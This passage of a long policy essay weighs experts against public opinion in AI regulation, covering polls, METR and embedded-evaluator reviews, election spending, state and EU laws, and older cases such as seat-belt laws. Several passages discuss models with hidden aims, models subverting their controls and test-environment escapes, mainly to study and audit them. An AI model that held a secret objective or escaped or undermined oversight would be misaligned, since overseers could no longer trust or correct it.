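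Surveys that compare experts with the public pick up differences in both what people know and what they stand to gain. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, April 2025) reports a survey of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts found through AI conferences. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to be good for the country over the next twenty years, against 17% of the public. They were also much more optimistic about medical care (84% against 44%) and about how people do their jobs (73% against 23%). The experts may know about medical uses that other people have not heard of, but being an expert on neural networks doesn't make someone an expert on wages. Some of the gap may also reflect who gains, since 76% of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, against 24% of the public.

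When Pew asked whether they worried more that the government would do too little or too much to regulate AI, 56% of the experts and 58% of the public said too little. A minister who rejects a rule because the voters who want it don't understand AI is therefore dismissing a worry that most of the experts share.

### What METR could establish about Anthropic's models

Outside experts can examine a developer's reasoning even when they can't repeat its tests. Anthropic argued in its August report that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend (misalignment). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do much damage rather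 than because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

These judgements are compatible, because someone can believe a conclusion and still think that the evidence offered does not prove it. But a conclusion that depends on what a model cannot do gets weaker with each new model, so METR's agreement about July's models is weak evidence about those that followed.

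The review also shows how much outsiders depend on what a firm tells them. METR's reviewers saw a private version of the report, and examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they had only that version to work from, so they could spot a bad inference in it but probably not an incident that the company had left out or failed to notice. Anthropic also had the right to veto their review, though it removed nothing.

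In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not give enough evidence for its conclusions about the danger that AI might speed up AI research too fast for people to manage. METR got much more data for its next review, which allowed it to disagree with Anthropic on a specific point about the models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

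Neither side knows enough to overrule everybody else. Anthropic can't reasonably ask the public to take its word, and METR did not claim to know that the models were dangerous. The reviews support a more modest rule requiring developers to produce better evidence and let outsiders check it, because a government can see that evidence is missing without knowing what it would show.

### Assessors inside the laboratories

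Some laboratories have started to give outside evaluators internal access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access as its own risk team, with company computers and desks. Anthropic may require narrow redactions but cannot veto what they publish. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for such arrangements. Outside testers have usually seen only the finished model, shortly before release, so they could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development.

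OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, the company named Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) explains that METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), while Goodfire will analyse models' inner workings, mostly for OpenAI's own researchers.

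The access is narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week unpaid pilot in which OpenAI approves the staff and decides which access requests to grant. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm it.

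Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise before release, the public could learn least about the models that pose them. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings, which may help OpenAI behave better but gives voters no more reason to believe the company.

Critics also question the assessors' independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks a financial auditor in that position would probably have to step aside. The objection is serious, but METR did publish a harsh review that Anthropic could have vetoed, and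 it is hard to find people who understand frontier models and have no friends who build them.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues that the science of losing control of AI is too immature for outsiders simply to verify companies' claims, and that investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other scientists could then form their own views and tell which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies. People would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they wouldn't have to trust their judgement.

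### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Most people will never read that evidence, and Viehoff doubted that they could pick the right expert without it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman was somewhat more hopeful. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), he listed five things a layperson can consider when experts disagree: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified evaluators think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

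Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree about whether AI might wipe out humanity. Hinton has put the chance at 10% to 20% within thirty years, while LeCun has called such fears "complete B.S." Their formal credentials do not favour either view, because they shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yoshua Bengio. They received it for making neural networks work, not for predicting how those networks would affect society.

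Goldman thought that laypeople who can't follow the technical arguments may still notice which expert has an answer to every objection, though he warned that a quick reply may show only skill in debate. When LeCun and Bengio argued opposite sides of this question in a public debate in Toronto in 2023, audience opinion shifted by only a few percentage points.

The number of experts on each side seems to favour Hinton. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, which is below Hinton's figure but far from dismissing the idea. Goldman cautions that a second expert's agreement adds nothing if he would have agreed with the first whatever the truth was. Suppose two experts are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions where both answers are equally likely. When they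 independently reach the same answer, it is right about 84% of the time, but when one copies the other, it is right only 70% of the time. AI researchers read the same papers and often share teachers, so their 2,778 answers are much weaker evidence than 2,778 independent ones would be.

LeCun's interests are a small reason to discount his view, since he worked for Meta until late 2025 and then started his own AI company. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He gave up something by leaving, though perhaps not very much at 75, and he has his own reasons not to withdraw his warnings now that he is widely known for them.

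Goldman thought track records could be especially useful, because laypeople can check a prediction that they could not have made. Someone who knows no astronomy can still see whether an eclipse arrives on time. Neither Hinton nor LeCun does well by this test. Hinton overestimated AI in 2016, when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still train them. LeCun underestimated it in 2022, when he said that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots soon gave the right answer when asked what happens to the object.

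Goldman's tests therefore give a layperson reason to take the danger seriously, since so many competent people do, but not to adopt Hinton's or LeCun's estimate of it. An official who banned frontier models on Hinton's authority, or refused to regulate them on LeCun's, would be asking the public to trust one man's judgment more than his record supports.

### What would earn deference

A group could earn deference by making checkable predictions in advance that bear directly on the rule it wants. Suppose a safety institute gives each of twenty new models a 10% chance of escaping from its test environment within a year, while the developers give each a 1% chance. If three escape, and the cases are independent, that result is about 200 times more likely under the institute's estimate than under the developers'. If none escapes, the result is nearly seven times more likely under the developers'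 estimate. A year or two of such comparisons would give better evidence about whom to believe than another debate about the year 2100, provided the more accurate group also predicted better than a simple trend line.

Researchers can also plant faults and see who finds them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model with a secret aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, but it could only talk to the model and could not see its inner workings or training data. A government could set similar tests for its own staff, outside assessors and the developers' safety teams before deciding whose findings should trigger a suspension. It would have to repeat the tests for each generation of models, because a team that can find a planted aim in a weak model may miss one in a model that is better at hiding it.

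## Who opposes AI regulation, and how far they have prevailed

A safety institute that had earned this kind of deference would seldom need it to overrule the public, because most people already want more AI regulation than they have. The organised opposition comes mainly from some AI companies, their investors and the politicians who agree with them. Usually, firms resist a rule that the public supports, or officials refuse to make or keep one. It is hard to find an AI rule that most of the public opposed. The industry is also divided, since Anthropic pays for campaigns in favour of stricter rules while the president of OpenAI helps fund campaigns against them.

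### A survey in seven countries

The best comparative evidence comes from *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026), which reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated their agreement that AI requires regulation from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. The average was 5.28, and national averages ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China.

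People can agree with a statement like that without giving anything up, so the researchers also asked respondents to choose between policies. Each respondent saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals, three about AI at work, three about policing and three about war. A proposal aimed either to protect people from AI's harms or to promote innovation. Either governments or technology firms would write it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally. The researchers combined these features at random so they could measure how much each one changed people's choices.

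Respondents chose a proposal 12 percentage points more often if it aimed at safety rather than innovation, an effect about four times as large as that of either other feature. Since they had to pick one proposal from each pair, they chose about 56% of the safety proposals and 44% of the innovation ones. But in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. Where the aims differed, respondents must have chosen the safety proposal about 60% of the time.

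Results varied by country. Chinese respondents leaned towards safety, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). It was significant without weighting the sample to match the population, so the result is better read as borderline than as evidence of indifference. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred rules written by governments. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and the Chinese preferred national ones, so the survey gives little support to the claim that citizens of the two leading AI powers want a world regulator.

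Lundgren and Tallberg also compared elites, whom they defined as people with a high level of education, a high income and a managerial or professional job, with everyone else. Elites favoured safety over innovation less strongly than other people did, but favoured government over firms more strongly. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. Most legislators and laboratory executives belong to this elite, so the result, if it holds up, supports Christiano's worry that people who decide for others tend to see the common good from their own position.

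The survey also found that respondents who correctly answered three factual questions about AI were more supportive of regulation than the rest, which counts against the claim that people want AI rules because they don't understand the technology. Those who thought AI risky were more supportive too, so worry does play a part, but the worried respondents weren't obviously uninformed.

Online surveys like this one have weaknesses. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, though excluding them barely changed the results. The panels in India, South Africa and the United Kingdom included few people with little education, so the researchers weighted some respondents about 16 or 17 times as heavily as the average respondent.

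### American polls in autumn 2026

American polls shortly before the midterm elections had similar results. The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Most Democrats (76%) and most Republicans (54%) said too quickly.

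In early October, 66% of respondents to a poll by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project that also advises on political messages, wanted more regulation of AI, and 12% wanted less. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reports that 62% of frequent AI users wanted more. A pollster with a political purpose might choose questions that suit it, but University of Southern California researchers found an even larger majority when they polled 2,980 people that month for a podcast on AI and data centres. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) reports that 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, including 68% of Republicans and 73% of people who use AI every day.

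People who want more regulation don't necessarily trust those who would write it. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said neither party could be trusted to handle AI well, more than chose either party. Navigator asked people which three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and industry came first with 48%, ahead of a new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration (33%), an international organisation (21%) and AI companies (21%). 17% trusted none of those listed.

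This gives some support to the expert mandate, though about half of the respondents left the experts out even with three choices each. Those who chose them may have been imagining experts whom Congress had appointed and could dismiss. The answers are about perceived legitimacy, and nobody asked respondents whether experts should be able to impose a rule that voters had rejected.

### What the polls leave open

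People who want more AI regulation may not support a particular rule. In 2024, pollsters asked Californians about SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of the most powerful models. In late August the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found about 70% in favour. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favour and 46% against, after telling respondents that it would create a new state agency and could expose small start-ups to fines of tens of millions of dollars. Most respondents had probably never thought about the bill before and relied on the pollster's description. A government that wants to license models above some threshold of computing power therefore can't assume that the 66% who told Navigator they wanted "more regulation" support its threshold.

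These surveys also didn't specify what people would have to give up for safety. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents could choose safety over innovation without learning how many months a safety test would delay a new medicine or how much it would add to the price of a subscription. Someone who uses an AI model at work may want stricter rules and still be furious when the model becomes unavailable because of one.

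People who support a policy may also care little about it. In Navigator's poll, 21% put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. That was three times the share in December 2025, but far below the 61% who named inflation. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last of 13 issues, even though the poll was commissioned by a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician who campaigns for AI safety. A legislator can fairly safely ignore a large majority if few of its members will base their vote on the issue, which may help explain why Congress has passed so little.

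Opinions may also change. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people's preferences depended on how risky they thought AI was, and compared this to nuclear power, where accidents have moved public opinion. Support for more regulation rose six points in Navigator's polls between December 2025 and October 2026. Support could fall if AI produced a popular cancer treatment. In some of the deliberative forums, people grew more favourable to AI as they learned about it.

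### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy's action against ChatGPT is perhaps the best-documented case of users resisting an AI rule. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority objected that the company had no legal basis for collecting its training data and did not check whether users were children. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in response. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called the order disproportionate.

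Many users got round Italy's block on ChatGPT. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) studied more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries who used the code-sharing site GitHub. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the block, then recovered. Over the same period, Italians used tools that hide a person's location much more, so the programmers probably recovered by reaching ChatGPT another way. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after explaining its use of data more clearly, letting people object to that use and starting to ask users their age.

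This is better evidence of resistance than a petition like the one for Fable, because people went to some trouble to evade the block. But it only covers users, and most Italians had probably never opened ChatGPT. Some people who evaded the block may also have supported the authority's demands and just wanted to finish their work. The authority had a reasonable claim to democratic authorisation, since Italy's parliament elects its members and it was enforcing a European privacy law. But it may not have known how much programmers relied on a four-month-old product, the kind of local knowledge Hayek thought central bodies lack.

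The episode also shows how hard it is to enforce a rule against users. The authority needed only one company's cooperation to change how ChatGPT handled data, but it could not have stopped thousands of programmers from using the chatbot.

### AI money in the midterm elections

In the United States, the two sides of the industry fought the 2026 elections through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on a campaign if they do not coordinate with the candidate. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The larger network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also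 among its largest donors. Citation Needed, a site that tracks the industry's political spending, notes that an affiliated nonprofit does not have to name its donors.

The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a nonprofit linked to Public First, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its money on elections, though Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to Public First.

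The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district in June. Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, came second. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat him, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Sledge puts their combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or about two-fifths of what the two networks spent on all primaries.

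He lost although his supporters outspent the opponents of regulation by almost two to one, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. A voter who wanted stricter AI rules could reasonably have chosen either man, so the result was not clearly a victory for those opponents. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won his race for the state senate after the White House had pressed him to drop a bill on AI transparency. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that he made the industry's money an issue in his campaign and planned to continue working on AI.

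Both networks spent much less in the autumn. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future mostly supported candidates in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost.

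This was a bad result for Leading the Future, but it's weak evidence of what voters think about AI rules. Republicans did badly across the country, including those whom the pro-regulation network supported, and AI was rarely the main issue of the campaign, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). Some voters also had no way to know AI was involved. In Texas, a branch of Leading the Future ran an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican congressional candidate, that called him a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned investment in technology to defeat China, but not AI itself (Texas Tribune, 2026). Gober won his primary, but people who voted for him because of that advertisement were not endorsing light regulation of AI.

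The money may still have influenced policy without changing any election result. A legislator who saw how much Leading the Future spent against Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill.

### Votes against data centres

Voters gave a much clearer answer about data centres, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* that on 3 November 2026, people in ten states voted against data centres on 40 of 41 local measures. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 21 measures in Ohio alone. Five towns there, including Granville and Urbana, banned data centres outright. Four others banned those that use more than 25 megawatts, roughly the average consumption of 20,000 American homes. A few measures, including some in Illinois, were only advisory.

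Most of these votes had consequences for the people who cast them, unlike answers to a poll. A town that bans data centres gives up property taxes and some jobs, so the results show that many voters will accept a loss to restrict at least one part of the AI industry.

However, voters worried about electricity, water, noise and land use, and their reasons had little to do with what AI models can do. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger about utility bills and pollution. In Texas, where several Democrats campaigned on the issue, much of the complaint was about money. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, cites an estimate that the state's tax exemption for data centres will cost it almost $3.3 billion. Someone could vote against a data centre next to her farm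 and be happy for the company to build it in another state and train the same model there.

Measures usually reach the ballot where people are already angry, so the towns that held these votes were not a random sample either. This concern does not apply to Ohio, where a Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71% of people statewide favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

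The votes are good examples of democratic consent to a rule that an industry opposes. The people of Granville were deciding about harm to themselves as third parties, and they may change their minds at a later election. Their votes do not authorise Congress to license AI models, just as a town's vote against an airport would not authorise anyone to redesign aircraft.

### California's two safety bills

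In legislatures, opponents of AI rules have more often weakened or delayed them than stopped them. They came closest to stopping them entirely in California. In August 2024 the state's legislature passed SB 1047 by about three to one in each chamber. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor, and it would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar disasters. OpenAI, Google, Meta and a16z opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democratic members of Congress. More than a hundred employees of AI companies supported it in an open letter. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

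Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that regulating only the largest models could create "a false sense of security", because a smaller model might be just as dangerous in a hospital or a power grid. He was claiming to understand the harm better than the legislature did, but his right to veto came from his election and the state's constitution, so the veto could be legitimate even if the argument was poor. The legislature could have overridden him with a two-thirds vote but did not try.

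Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and a year after the veto he signed a different bill, SB 53, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. The largest developers must publish and follow a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office, and not punish employees who raise concerns. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require outside audits or forbid the release of a dangerous model.

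The industry's opponents could fairly say that lobbying removed the strongest parts of the earlier bill. Newsom could answer that his advisers emphasised transparency because so much about the risks remained unknown. Both explanations are probably partly true. The result resembles the modest rule that METR's reviews of Anthropic support, but it lacks an outside auditor, so someone else has to check the evidence.

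### New York and Colorado

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act by large majorities in June 2025. The original bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers agreed to bring it close to California's SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and a new state office will oversee them. These duties will still begin on 1 January 2027, although Leading the Future kept one of the law's authors out of Congress.

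Opponents had more success in Colorado. The state's AI Act of 2024 would have required companies to guard against discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The legislature postponed the act, and then Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department challenged it in court. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), in May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a law that mainly requires companies to notify people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version removed many safety and testing requirements.

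Colorado's elected legislators made that change, so it formally has democratic consent. But they made it while the federal government was suing the state and threatening its funding. If they still thought the original act was right and gave it up because of the pressure, the vote is weaker evidence of what Coloradans wanted. Their consent would then be like Anthropic's agreement to testing after the Fable order.

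### The EU's postponement

The European Union also retreated after businesses complained. Under the AI Act, companies whose systems help make important decisions, such as whom to hire or who gets credit, were due to meet its "high-risk" requirements from 2 August 2026. In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission proposed a delay that November, and the European Parliament and national governments agreed to one. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Most high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028.

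The delay came about partly because of lobbying and partly because the technical standards that would have told companies how to comply were late. A firm can hardly meet a requirement to test for bias if nobody has settled what counts as an adequate test. However, people whom an algorithm wrongly rejects for a job or a loan will have less protection for at least sixteen more months, and many civil society groups opposed the change. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, Germans were among the strongest supporters of safety over innovation, so the delay may well have been unpopular with those who knew about it.

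Someone who requires democratic consent should still regard the postponement as legitimate, since the bodies that passed the original act also amended it. The delay did not cover the rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission began enforcing in August as planned. Opponents won a delay to the high-risk rules, which remain law.

### Federal attempts to override the states

In Washington, opponents of state AI laws have tried repeatedly since 2025 to pre-empt them. By the start of December 2026, Congress had not passed any of their proposals:

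| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | The House passed a budget bill with a ten-year freeze on state AI laws | The Senate removed the freeze by 99 votes to 1 |
| November 2025 | Republicans tried again, with the annual defence bill as the main vehicle | Congress left the language out |
| December 2025 | President Trump's Executive Order 14365 set up a task force to sue states and barred those with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money | States continued to pass AI laws |
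| March 2026 | The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress did not enact one |
| June 2026 | A draft House bill proposed a three-year pre-emption | Its sponsors introduced a narrower bill in July |
| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where they conflict | Still a proposal in late November |

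The Senate vote matters most because it was a nearly unanimous decision by the elected body with the clearest power to override the states. Congress can legitimately pre-empt state laws even if the states and most voters object. An executive order can tell the Justice Department to sue, but it can't cancel a state's law. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, made this objection the week after the president signed the order, and EPIC later argued that the Federal Trade Commission has no power to pre-empt state laws either. Defenders of the administration can reply that the president was also elected and that a court will decide each lawsuit. That defends the lawsuits reasonably well, but it is a weaker defence of withholding broadband money, which puts pressure on a state whether or not its law is valid.

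The order did not much deter the states, which were regulating AI more and more six months later, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

Pre-emption need not mean less regulation. The narrower House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create national requirements for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In exchange, it would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still make rules for companies that use AI and rules to protect children. Developers would write one set of safety reports instead of several, which is a reasonable goal. But California and New York could not respond to a new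 danger by strengthening the parts of their laws that matter most for frontier models.

The bill did not get far in 2026. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by 17 September. Senate talks also stalled that month. Opponents of regulation therefore failed to override the states, but they did not face a federal law on frontier safety either.

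Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and the FRONTIER Act's supporters are already revising it. In November Representative Lori Trahan, its leading Democratic sponsor, proposed making it a floor, so that state laws would survive if they protected people more than the federal law. A judge or an agency would then have to decide which law was more protective. If New York required incident reports within three days and the federal law required an annual independent audit, they would have to weigh speed against thoroughness, and a company that disliked New York's rule would have a strong reason to argue that the federal law protected people better.

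## Whether later acceptance can justify an unpopular rule

Few AI rules have faced a hostile majority so far, but a stricter one, such as a ban on AI companions, might. Its supporters would probably predict that people will be glad of the rule once they have lived with it. Governments have made the same prediction about rules on road tolls, seat belts, alcohol and fluoride, and they have sometimes been right. But a correct prediction does not settle whether people's later approval gave the government the right to act before they approved.

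### Stockholm's congestion charge

Stockholm is the best-documented success. Eliasson (2014) recounts in *The Stockholm congestion charges* that the city's Social Democratic mayor promised before the 2002 election that there would be no road tolls in the next term. Her party then needed the Greens' support to form a national government, and the Greens demanded a trial of congestion charging in return. From January to July 2006, drivers paid one or two euros each time they drove into or out of the inner city on a weekday, up to six euros a day.

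Officials had hoped to cut traffic across the boundary by 10–15%, and it fell by about 22%. On the main roads, delays fell by a third in the morning rush and by half in the afternoon. Support for the charge among the city's residents changed as follows, leaving out people who were undecided:

| Date | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Spring 2004 | 43% |
| Just before the trial | 34% |
| During the trial | 53% |
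| Referendum, September 2006 | 53% |
| December 2007 | 65% |
| Late 2013 | 72% |

The centre-right parties, which had opposed the charge, won the elections held on the same day as the referendum. They had promised to respect the result, and they brought the charge back in August 2007. They also earmarked the revenue for a new bypass, which probably helped motorists accept the charge. Among car owners who paid the charge often, support rose from a low of 15% to 53% in 2011.

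New York's experience has been more mixed. Its toll for driving into lower Manhattan gained support mostly among people who lived with the quieter streets. In December 2024, a month before the state introduced the $9 toll, 29% of the state's voters supported it and 51% opposed it. Streetsblog Mass (2026) reports that three months after the toll began, voters in the city favoured keeping it by 42% to 35%, while voters across the state still leaned against it. That summer, Siena College (2025) found that the state's voters favoured ending the toll by 44% to 37%, and suburban voters by two to one.

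### Seat-belt laws

In July 1984, Gallup found that 65% of Americans opposed laws requiring seat belt use. The federal government had just told carmakers to fit airbags or automatic belts unless states with two-thirds of the population passed such laws by 1989, so carmakers paid for campaigns in favour of the laws. By late 1986, Time reported, 26 states had passed one, but voters in Massachusetts and Nebraska had just repealed theirs. The margin was 53% to 47% in Massachusetts and 561 votes out of more than half a million in Nebraska, the latter according to an early count in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986).

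The laws did change behavior. A senator told the Nebraska Legislature that 23% of people in the state wore belts in 1984, before the law, and 45% in 1985, under it. After the repeal, the figure fell to 32%. Both states later passed new laws, and when opponents forced another referendum in Massachusetts in 1994, voters kept the law. Federal surveys in the 2000s found that more than four in five Americans supported belt laws.

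By 2015, 88.5% of Americans wore seat belts, according to Insurance Journal's *Seat Belt Usage in Massachusetts Has Grown but Still Lags U.S* (2016). But 69.5% of people in New Hampshire also wore them, though the state has never required adults to. Much of the increase in seat belt use might therefore have happened without the laws, and some of the later support for the laws may have come from people who already wore belts for other reasons.

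### Rules that people did not come to accept

Ten years before the belt laws, the same federal safety agency had tried a stricter method. The National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004) describes the ignition interlock, which the agency required in new cars from August 1973. The car would start only if the driver sat down and then pulled out or fastened the belt. Sensors in the passenger seat could mistake a bag of groceries for a person and keep the car from starting. The device increased belt use, as Marist Poll notes, but only 11% to 14% of Americans wore belts at the time, so it annoyed nearly everyone who bought a new car. Jerry Mashaw, a legal scholar who has written a history of car safety, says Congress received more letters about the interlock than about President Nixon's dismissal of the Watergate prosecutor.

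Congress banned the requirement in October 1974, about fourteen months after it began. President Gerald Ford signed the ban, and in his *Statement on Signing the Motor Vehicle and School bus Safety Amendments* (1974) he also urged all Americans to buckle up. In the early 2000s, decades after the anger had faded, the agency still could not require such a device, or even a continuous warning buzzer, although 25% of Americans did not wear belts. The officials who imposed the interlock were right about the danger, but by moving too far ahead of the public they lost the power to require milder measures as well.

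National Prohibition had much stronger democratic credentials than the interlock. Two-thirds of each chamber of Congress proposed the Eighteenth Amendment in 1917, and three-quarters of the states had ratified it by January 1919. Its supporters believed they had a moral mandate, since they blamed alcohol for violence against wives and for children's poverty, and they had won a larger majority than ordinary laws need. But state legislatures, not voters, ratified the amendment. Ohio voters narrowly rejected it in a 1919 referendum, and the Supreme Court ruled that their vote had no effect.

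Prohibition also achieved part of its purpose. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that Americans' alcohol consumption fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level, then rose to 60–70% within several years. Drinkers adapted more by turning to smugglers and illegal bars than by abstaining. After thirteen years, most people still had not come to accept the law. When the states elected conventions in 1933 to decide on repeal, about 73% of voters chose delegates who favoured it.

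American towns have added fluoride to drinking water since 1945 to prevent tooth decay, and some are now stopping. Charniak (2026), in *Two Rivers City Council votes 7-2 to end fluoride*, reports that a Wisconsin city ended fluoridation in September 2026 because councillors thought they should not force it on residents. Utah banned fluoridation statewide in 2025, and Florida soon followed.

Utah legislators objected to imposing fluoride on residents, but their ban took the choice away from local voters. According to Bloomberg Law's *Utah Becomes First State to Ban Community Water Fluoridation*, towns there previously needed a majority vote to start or stop adding fluoride. Voters in Salt Lake County had approved it in 2000. The new law forbids local governments to allow fluoridation, whatever their residents want. The legislators' decision and the one in Two Rivers also reflect the views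 of elected politicians, which may differ from what most residents wanted.

The city council of Calgary, Canada, stopped fluoridating its water in 2011. Researchers later found more tooth decay among children there than in Edmonton, which had kept fluoridation, and in 2021 about 62% of Calgary's voters chose to bring it back. People may have valued fluoride more once they could see what happened without it.

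### Why some rules gained support

Four features might explain which rules people came to accept:

| Rule | Benefit that people could see | Daily burden | Trial period | Popular vote after people had tried it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm's charge | Shorter queues | A small fee | Yes | Yes |
| Seat-belt laws | Rarely | A few seconds | No | In a few states |
| Interlock | Rarely | A car that might not start | No | No |
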